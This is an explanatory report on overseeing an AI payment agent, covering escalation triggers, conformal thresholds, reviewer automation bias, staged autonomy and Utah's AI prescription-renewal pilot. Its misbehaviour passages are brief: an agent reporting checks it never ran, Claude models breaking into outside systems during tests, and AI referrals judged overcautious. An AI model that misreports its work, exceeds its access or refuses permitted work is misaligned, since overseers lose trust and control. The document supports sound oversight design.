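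Stating the costs helped when the model also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost action 65% of the time without stated costs or long reasoning, and 87% of the time with both. Ordinary software can apply the formula correctly every time, so there is little reason to accept 87%. Estimating *p* is the hard part. The best-trained model in the study, a small Qwen model trained on worked examples, made almost no mistakes when it had the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up some figures, and its score fell to about 84%.

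#### Training an agent to judge itself

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports better results from rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. That would help the payment company with a supplier whose invoices are always hard to read, but less with an invoice the agent misreads one time in ten. The main tests used small models in text-based simulations.

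Another approach trains a separate program on records of the agent's runs, without changing the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this using features such as how uncertain the agent was in its early steps, and reports gains in calibration and discrimination. In a near-zero-error domain, however, the program has few failures to learn from. The payment company has only 20 a month after its hard checks.

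Training an agent to give better answers might teach it to answer when it should escalate. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, looked for this effect in a small model that answered questions about British financial rules. In the first run, training on answer quality cut the share of necessary escalations the model made from 100% to 50%. In a second, nearly identical run, the same kind of training raised it from 50% to 100%. Training aimed at escalation made no measurable difference.

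The test had only eight questions, and about a quarter of them called for escalation, so a single question probably caused each swing. Sarkar therefore presents the variation itself as the main finding. The study can't show whether training on answer quality harms escalation. Sarkar also wrote the escalation labels from templates, without compliance experts, so even a larger test would have measured only how well the model matched those templates. A company that wants to train or test escalation needs its own experts to decide which past cases should have gone to a person.

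### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from past cases so that the average loss stays within a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method. It works with any score, calibrated or not, although a score with poor discrimination sends more cases to people. For the payment company, it would work like this:

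1. Collect *n* past payments and establish which ones were wrong.
2. Try a range of confidence thresholds, from lenient to strict.
3. For each threshold, count the wrong payments that the agent would have released without review. Add one, then divide by *n* + 1.
4. Choose the most lenient threshold for which the result is no higher than the target *α*.

The condition in the last step is

(wrong payments released + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

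Adding the extra one counts the next, unseen payment as an error. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states the conditions for the guarantee. A stricter threshold must never increase the loss on any case, which holds here because escalating more payments can't cause the agent to release more wrong ones. The past and future cases must also be exchangeable, which roughly means shuffling them together wouldn't change the statistics.

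With a target of one in 10,000, the company needs at least 9,999 labelled payments, so one month's queue of 9,920 is slightly too small. At that minimum, the chosen threshold must let no wrong payments through. With 20,000 labelled payments, it could let through at most one.

This is fewer than the 30,000 clean cases that the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over both the next payment and the past cases that the company collected. A company with an unlucky set of past payments can get a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. The guarantee also covers only errors that never reach the reviewer, so any that the reviewer misses add to the total.

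#### Why changed conditions break it

If the company signs up fifty new suppliers or its provider replaces the model, past payments no longer represent future ones, and the guarantee lapses without warning. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a limit on the extra risk. This limit depends on how far the new cases differ from the old. If one invoice in 100 is of a new kind, the limit is one percentage point, which is 100 times the company's target.

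Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's error rate was above the target. Errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix those cases, but it worked well when conditions changed gradually. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), reordering a set of school mathematics problems alone pushed the standard method past a 5% target in every run of two tests. A method that updated its evidence after each result stayed within the target.

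Updating the rules requires prompt feedback, but the payment company may not hear about a wrong payment for weeks. Once the agent releases most payments without human review, the company also stops learning which of those payments were right.

The conditions can change even if the invoices stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a model loses its guarantee if its developers set the threshold while it answers alone and later let it read other agents' answers. So if the company adds a second model's opinion to its agent's instructions, it has to collect new scores and set the threshold again.

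*CORA* (2026) applies the method directly to actions, limiting the share of harmful actions by an agent that operates a mobile phone. The user chooses the limit. For the payment company, the method is a sound way to set the low-confidence trigger, which accounts for 70 of its 1,000 escalations, but it would not be a good reason to remove the other six triggers.

### Handing over the case

Research on escalation mostly stops at the decision to escalate. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), for instance, leaves open how to design the human review that follows. A company still has to design that review, because escalating a case achieves little if the reviewer can't tell what is wrong.

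For the pump motor, the case file should contain:

- the proposed payment, with its payee, account, amount and date
- the trigger that escalated it, such as "no bank details on the invoice"
- the original invoice, purchase order and supplier record, with the relevant fields side by side
- the searches the agent ran, taken from the software's own log, including any that found nothing
- the question that the reviewer has to answer, and the deadline

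The log matters because an agent may report a check it never made. A record of a failed search for deposits also helps the reviewer, who may know that the buyer keeps them in a separate folder.

A specific question often works better than a request to review the whole payment. The plant manager can answer "Has anybody already paid for this motor?" in ten seconds. Lin and colleagues describe methods for choosing the question whose answer would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. They also warn against asking people for facts they may not know. A clerk in accounts, for instance, can't say what the plant manager bought.

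The type of problem should determine who receives the case. A question about whether goods arrived should go to the warehouse, and one about a bank account should go to someone who can call the supplier on a number already on file. The recipient needs the authority to reject the payment and, under maker-checker, can't be the person who entered the supplier's details. Each recipient also needs a named deputy so that cases are still reviewed when the recipient is on holiday.

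#### The time limit and the default

The deadline should be based on the last moment when a decision is still useful. If an invoice is due on Friday and the bank needs a day, the reviewer has until Thursday morning. The orchestrator could send the case to the deputy on Wednesday, which leaves a day to make a phone call.

If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold, even if that means a late fee. Silence must never count as approval, because then people would check the fewest payments on the busiest days.

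Other work needs a different default. A trading agent left with only one of two offsetting positions may do better to sell it than to wait. When a hospital system flags a possible dangerous drug interaction, the question can't wait overnight, so an unanswered alert should go straight to whoever is on duty. The company has to choose the default for each type of action before launch, when it has time to consider the consequences of waiting.

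### When the queue fills up

A thousand escalations a month is about 48 per working day. At seven and a half minutes each, they take six hours, which is a comfortable load for one reviewer. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices and escalations rise by half, the reviewer faces nine hours of work each day, and the backlog grows until payments are late.

Raising the amount limit from $20,000 to $50,000 might take several hundred payments out of the queue overnight, but it would also end human review of payments on which a single error could cost up to $10,000, even after the usual recoveries. Nobody would notice a difference for months, because reviewers find only one error in every 500 payments this trigger sends them.

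The company can prevent this by treating a threshold like a payment limit. The person who runs the queue may propose a change, but someone else has to approve it after seeing how many errors the current setting has caught. The orchestrator should also stop the agent from preparing new payments once the queue reaches a set length. Suppliers will complain about the late payments, which puts pressure on the company to hire another reviewer or fix the invoice problem.

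A falling escalation rate can be just as misleading. If escalations drop from 1,000 to 700 a month, the agent may have improved, or the company may have received simpler invoices. But a new model may be assigning higher confidence to its wrong answers, or a software update may have renamed a field so that one of the checks no longer runs.

In Sarkar's study, a fixed rule blocked any answer that cited no regulation and sent the question to a person. The rule raised the share of necessary escalations made by a crude baseline program from zero to two-thirds. It never blocked an answer from the language models, because they cited something every time they answered. Yet some configurations of the models missed half of the necessary escalations. A manager who saw only how many answers the rule blocked would have concluded that the models were behaving well.

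Checking a small random sample of the payments that nobody reviewed would not reveal much, because errors are too rare. With six errors in 8,920 payments, a sample of 300 would contain none about 82% of the time. The company can learn more by comparing supplier statements with everything it paid.

The company can also test the triggers directly. Each week, somebody can feed the system a few invented invoices that should set off particular triggers, such as one from a new supplier or one with no bank details, while software blocks the payments. If a trigger doesn't fire, the company knows it is broken, regardless of the escalation rate.

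## Making human review catch errors

The invented company sends 1,000 payments a month to its reviewers, and 14 of them are wrong. The estimates so far assume that reviewers catch three errors in four. In published experiments, people checking for known errors have caught from 14% to 88% of them. Some errors are harder to see than others, but the catch rate also depends on three things a company can influence: how rare the errors are, how long the person has been checking and what the screen shows first.

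### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured it by giving 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Each exercise had five answers, which the researchers had already marked right or wrong. For about half the teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an AI system had.

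When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. In a regression, the AI label increased this gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Teachers could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, but both groups still gave grades far from it. So removing the word "AI" from a payment reviewer's screen would help only a little, because the reviewer would still see a proposed amount.

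Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong estimate led them to abandon a correct one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

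The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra effort. A payment screen that requires one click to approve but a six-field form to reject would discourage reviewers from rejecting wrong payments in the same way.

In accounting, the evidence is mostly observational. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study in which Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie examined task records from 79 firms that use AI bookkeeping software and surveyed 277 accountants. Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its entries, even those it had flagged as uncertain. Because these firms had chosen to use AI, the software's effects can't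 be separated from the effects of being the kind of firm that buys it. To address this, Choi and Xie registered an experiment with about 300 accountants in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025).

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as they followed advice from an AI designed to be fair. A bank therefore probably can't rely on its loan officers to notice that a model is biased.

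Some professionals trust AI too little. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes findings that experienced auditors discount advice that relies on AI, apparently because it threatens their standing as experts. A payment reviewer with that attitude would reject many correct payments.

Laboratory results may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks like their real work, and the studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much less. A clerk who knows the company's suppliers should do better than an online worker paid by the task, provided the clerk has time to check.

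### Errors too rare to look for

If 14 in 1,000 payments contain an error, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each payment will encounter an error about every six hours. People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed that radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

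When almost everything they check is normal, people want stronger evidence before they report a problem, and they stop searching sooner. This helps them maximise the number of correct answers, but it also makes them miss more wrong payments.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. After a practice round, one group worked mostly on blocks of images in which 10% were blasts. These students knew the percentage, but nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they missed 51% of the blasts.

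Combining several students' answers by vote raised the miss rate. The students were right about blasts slightly less than half the time, and voting increases errors when each voter is usually wrong, as it did on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. The miss rate kept rising as the researchers added votes, up to the maximum of seven. Errors in a payment queue are even rarer than the blasts were, but a reviewer can check a payment against documents, while the students had only the image.

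### Approving by habit

Attention also fades over time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

The best recent data on approvals comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asks the user before it runs a command that could change something. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

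A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. The low approval rate for plans may also reflect users' preferences, since there are many reasonable ways to write a program. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

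Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different testers. The payment company's reviewers have more reason to care, but they too will see a long run of correct payments before each wrong one.

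Some users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A manager who counted only the remaining approvals wouldn't see how many commands no longer went through review.

### Two failed approvals at Citigroup

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders who had financed the cosmetics company Revlon. It mistakenly also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal, according to Midpage's (2022) summary of the appeal court's ruling.

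Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to handle this in Flexcube, the bank's software, was to enter the whole loan as repaid, send the interest to the lenders and direct the principal to an internal account. But Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless somebody overrode that default, as the law firm Cadwalader explains. To redirect the principal, the user had to set the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields. According to another law firm, Lowenstein, only PRINCIPAL was set.

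In Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and an approver gave it a final review, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. None of them noticed the error. According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, all three wrongly believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and they expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

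The bank discovered the mistake the next day and got about $385 million back by asking for it. The trial court let the remaining lenders keep their money. In September 2022, an appeals court reversed that decision and ruled that they must return $500 million (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022).

The three approvals were not independent, because each person checked the same screen with the same wrong idea of how it worked. A fourth person with the same training would probably have changed nothing, but a line on the screen reading "$894 million will leave the bank" might have changed the outcome.

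In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and both an employee and a second official missed the error (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, Financial Times report in The Irish Times, 2025). The Financial Times traced the error to a backup screen that prefilled the amount field with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete.

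A third employee noticed that the account balances looked wrong 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment. The bank reversed the payment several hours later. No money left the bank, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. Citigroup said that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that its controls had promptly identified the error, as quoted by The Edge Singapore.

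The third employee caught the error by looking at different evidence from the first two. Ordinary software could have caught it earlier by rejecting the amount when it was entered. Similarly, a fixed limit on the whole basket would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken trade in 2022.

Errors as large as the Revlon payment are uncommon, but others have occurred. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions five publicly reported wire mistakes since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

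### Measures that experiments support

People rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs of this kind reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so companies should expect reviewers to complain about them.

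For the pump motor, the reviewer would open the invoice, the purchase order and the emails about the order, enter the amount due, and only then see the agent's form. A reviewer who has already seen "$5,000" will probably look for $5,000 in the documents, and both the invoice and the order show it. Having to work out the amount gives the reviewer more reason to check whether the company has already paid a deposit.

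*Trusting the Tool* notes that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The agent should therefore link to the email that mentions the deposit so that the reviewer can read it in a few seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the amount is correct is more likely to persuade the reviewer than to help them check it.

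#### Entering a key field again

Comparing two numbers by eye is a weak check. In a 2011 experiment, Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace had 195 students enter data from paper forms. Students who checked their entries by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who entered everything twice and had software flag the differences. Checking by eye wasn't significantly better than not checking.

The company's reviewers can do the same with the most important fields. On an invoice from a new supplier, the reviewer would type the bank account number from the original document, and software would compare it with the agent's. For the amount, the reviewer would add the price and tax, subtract any deposit, and enter the result. The experiment covered only copying, so the benefit of recalculating an amount is less certain. Neither method helps if the invoice itself is fraudulent.

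#### Planting known errors

The mammogram study also shows how to measure a catch rate. The researchers knew which of the inserted cases had cancer, so they could count the misses. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

At the payment company, somebody would introduce errors into a few correct payments each week and put them in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Hsu and colleagues recommend this kind of test for reflexive approval. Singapore's IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

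A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between about 53% and 89%. If the reviewer catches 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 66% to 82%. Reviewing 100 planted errors a month would take reviewers just over eight hours.

The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that reach reviewers. The hard checks already stop most simple mistakes, such as a changed digit in an account number. Better tests would involve a deposit that appears only in an old email, or an invoice reissued under a new number. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the company will overestimate its catch rate.

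Planting errors may improve the catch rate as well as measure it. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images each person saw were known cases, and the platform gave the right answer immediately after each one. Blasts (immature blood cells) made up 20% of the known cases for some participants and 50% for others. Among the unlabelled images, 20% were blasts. Participants in the 20% group missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images. Those in the 50% group missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

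The experiment supports including many errors among the test cases. But every participant saw some test cases, so it can't show how much they help compared with having none. The company's 100 planted errors would raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from 1.4% to about 10%. The students in the earlier experiment missed half the blasts at that rate, but they had no feedback during the main task. The company should therefore tell its reviewers straight away when they miss a planted error.

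Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. They then corrected these probabilities using the known cases, with the formula

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

*p* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected one, and cases with known answers determine *α* and *β*. If people systematically understate the chance of a blast, the correction raises their estimates. The researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged those of nine people, and then corrected the average. This method missed about 9% of blasts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%, while a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts.

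This method works well for cheap image labels, but reviewing every payment nine times would be far too expensive. Correcting individual answers without the final correction to the average made the results worse, and people missed about 60% of the blasts. A company with one reviewer per payment should instead use planted errors for feedback and measurement.

### Measures that are only plausible

The obvious lesson of the Revlon case is to show reviewers the exact payee, account and amount, and Hsu and colleagues require this for actions that need approval. The screen should state the effect in plain words, such as "$5,000 will leave the company for account 4471 at another bank". A warning that "funds will be sent" appears with every payment, so it gives the reviewer no reason to stop. Showing these details is easy to add and hard to object to, but none of the experiments above tested it.

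A second approver who can't see the first one's decision is a reasonable safeguard for very large payments. If the second can see it, they may assume that the first checked carefully, and the first may assume that the second will. Hiding the decision doesn't prevent errors that both would make anyway, as the blood cell experiment shows, so the second approver should start from different evidence, such as the supplier's own statement, and ideally have been trained by someone else.

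Limiting reviews per hour addresses attention loss and time pressure. Allowing five minutes per payment would limit a reviewer to 12 an hour, and the software could enforce this by not showing the next payment until the five minutes are up. But a fixed pace also gives a bored reviewer time to think about something else. The experiments didn't test breaks or mixed duties, but they show that performance declines over long sessions, which supports those remedies at least as much as a cap.

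Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, as European law requires for some decisions about individuals. So refusing should take no more clicks than approving, and a reviewer's bonus shouldn't depend on how many payments go out. The experiment with 2,784 people indirectly supports the recommendation about clicks, but the one about bonuses is based on common sense.

### Do reviewers add anything except delay?

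There is a reasonable case for removing the reviewers entirely. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does.

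*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) explains how human review can reduce accuracy. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability to help them. When the AI was confident, participants were right less often than if they had simply followed its estimate, mainly because they put too much faith in their own judgement. The best arrangement left cases to the AI when it was confident and sent uncertain ones to people.

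Even that benefit may be shrinking. The experiment used GPT-4o, and the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Anthropic's test supports the same conclusion. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers blocked 143, but the automated check had also blocked all but six of those, so using both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. In an earlier test, however, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

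These results are a strong argument against a reviewer who has the same facts as the AI and less patience, but a much weaker one against a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't. In the meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. For the payment company, the equivalent is a call to the plant manager, or a supplier's statement that the agent never received.

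The objection also depends on the catch rate. A good case file, with all the documents in one place, might cut a careful review from seven and a half minutes to five. The 1,000 reviews would then take about 83 hours a month and cost roughly $3,300 at $40 an hour. At an average loss of $1,000 per wrong payment, reviewers who catch 75% of the 14 errors would prevent about $10,500 in losses. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, they would prevent about $1,900, less than the reviews cost. They would break even at a catch rate of about 24%.

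If reviewers also turned 1% of the correct payments into wrong ones, they would add about ten errors a month, almost as many as they catch. A reviewer who finds a problem should therefore reject the payment, give a reason, and leave the correction to a clerk. The corrected payment then has to go through the hard checks again.

### The final count

Each month, the company's reviewers see 14 wrong payments, catch 75% of them and let an average of 3.5 through. The triggers miss another six, so about 9.5 wrong payments remain, but the error budget allows only one.

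Four of those six errors come from missing facts, such as the plant manager's card purchase, so a reviewer with only the usual documents would miss them too. The company could require staff to report every card purchase the same day and have software block any invoice that matches one. The table is based on the assumption that this measure, and similar ones for the other missing facts, would stop all four.

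| Change (invented example) | Wrong payments left each month |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 |
| Review all 9,920 payments | 8.0 |
| Raise the catch rate from 75% to 90% | 7.4 |
| Add a blind second reviewer who catches 75% of what the first misses | 6.9 |
| Catch every error that reaches a reviewer | 6.0 |
| Get the four missing facts into the records | 5.5 |

Recording the missing facts would help most, even more than perfect reviewers would. Reviewing every payment would help least, because it would take about 743 extra hours and show reviewers only two more errors that they could recognise. It might even lower the catch rate, since only one in 500 of the payments reviewed would contain an error.

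A simulation of US food benefits in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the same limit. Simulated reviewers checked cases that an AI had flagged as likely errors. Even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met their target. Adding ordinary review, which could also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. These results depend on assumed detection rates, but improving the AI's accuracy on the errors it can detect would not help it find the other kinds.

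If the payment company recorded the missing facts and raised its catch rate to 90%, about 3.4 wrong payments a month would remain. Two of those would bypass the reviewers, which alone is twice the error budget of one a month. To get down to one, the company would have to stop both and have reviewers catch 93% of the 14 they see, or improve its hard checks so that fewer than 20 errors get through them.

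## Extending the agent's freedom in stages

At the invented company, people now see only the payments that a trigger escalates, and about 9.5 wrong payments a month still go out. This is the third of four stages in giving an agent more freedom, and the company has reached it too early, judging by the figures. Each stage needs an entry condition, evidence that the agent meets it, and an event that returns the agent to an earlier stage.

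### Four stages

| Stage | Entry condition | Supporting evidence | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent runs beside the clerks, and nobody acts on its forms | Its login can't reach the bank or change a record | Tests on archived invoices, and a failed attempt to pay from its login | Any effect on a live system ends the trial |
| 2. A person approves every payment | The hard checks work, and reviewers catch most planted errors | Months of comparison with the clerks' payments | Errors before review rise above the rate measured in stage 1 |
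| 3. People review escalated payments and audit a random sample of the rest | All the errors that would still go out fit the error budget | Triggers that ran silently while people reviewed everything | Audits or supplier statements point to more errors than the budget allows |
| 4. Selected payments go out with no review | Software blocks everything outside narrow limits | A separate record for that kind of payment in stage 3 | One payment outside the limits |

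In the first stage, software compares the agent's form with the clerk's, and a person resolves any differences. This gives the company up to 10,000 comparisons a month without risking any money. But it can't reveal errors that the agent and the clerk both make. It also can't show how one of the agent's mistakes leads to another, because only the clerk's payments reach the ledger.

Somebody has to test that the agent is isolated from outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

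Even with a person approving every payment, the company would expect about eight wrong payments a month. Starting the second stage with a tenth of its invoices would lower the average to 0.8 a month, but evidence would then accumulate ten times more slowly.

The company isn't ready for the third stage at full volume, because six errors a month would bypass its reviewers and the budget allows only one. Some kinds of payment may be ready much sooner than others. A fixed monthly rent payment to a known account could reach the fourth stage while payments to new suppliers stay in the second. For agents that act without approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the system can halt a dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve important data, undo changes and recover fully.

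The orchestrator should carry out the move back automatically. A manager with late payments and angry suppliers will find reasons to wait another week.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system interviews the patient, checks for side effects and drug interactions, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

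Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could act alone in that class. The signed terms, in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), are looser:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
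2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first two phases in the same way. The difference from the press report is large because the agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes. Counting 250 renewals in each class would mean 2,250 reviews before the system acted alone in all nine. With a single count of 250 patients, a class that makes up 2% of renewals would get about five reviews. One of the smaller classes is blood thinners, where a mistake can be dangerous.

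The agreement also names what Doctronic must measure in the first phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but it doesn't give a number either. By the rule of three, even 250 patients without a serious error would be compatible with a serious-error rate of 1.2%.

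Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It is weak evidence for prescription renewal, which is a different task from urgent care.

#### What has happened since

The pilot has moved more slowly than the company expected. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic hoped to move soon to fully automated refills. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians were still reviewing every case seven months after the launch. The article describes the second phase as a review of 10% of cases, much less than the agreement requires.

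In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved, so this way of counting can only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians can agree on a bad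 renewal if both rely on the medical history the system collected.

The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had also received an outside report that found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. Pan and colleagues warn that incident counts need to be read against the total number of cases. The state could conclude much less from 100 renewals without an incident than from 10,000.

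The state can modify or end the pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would return Doctronic to the previous phase. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after it began. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every decision before it took effect, which will no longer be the case once the second phase starts.

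The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and Utah has extended the experiment to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on.

Public accounts from finance are less detailed. Hsu and colleagues report that BNY has a dedicated approval process for releasing the agents its employees build. But they don't give error rates for BNY or Stripe, or say under what condition Stripe would stop reviewing its agents' code. Another bank would need this information to copy the arrangement.

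### How much a random audit finds

In the third stage, most payments go out unseen, so the company audits a random sample of everything it has paid. If a share *p* of payments is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong payment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 9.5 in 10,000 payments are wrong, an audit of 300 payments a month has only about a one-in-four chance of including a wrong one. The table assumes that auditing each payment takes seven and a half minutes.

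| Payments audited in a month | Chance of including a wrong one | Wrong payments a month that a clean audit can't rule out | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 100 | 38 |
| 500 | 38% | 60 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 30 | 125 |
| 3,000 | 94% | 10 | 375 |

The middle rows correspond to Utah's planned 5% to 10%. The third column matters more than the second, because a manager who sees an audit of 300 payments that finds no errors may conclude that the agent is safe, even though that result would be unsurprising if the company were making 100 wrong payments a month. Auditing 3,000 payments is much better, but it takes about three-quarters as long as quickly reviewing every payment.

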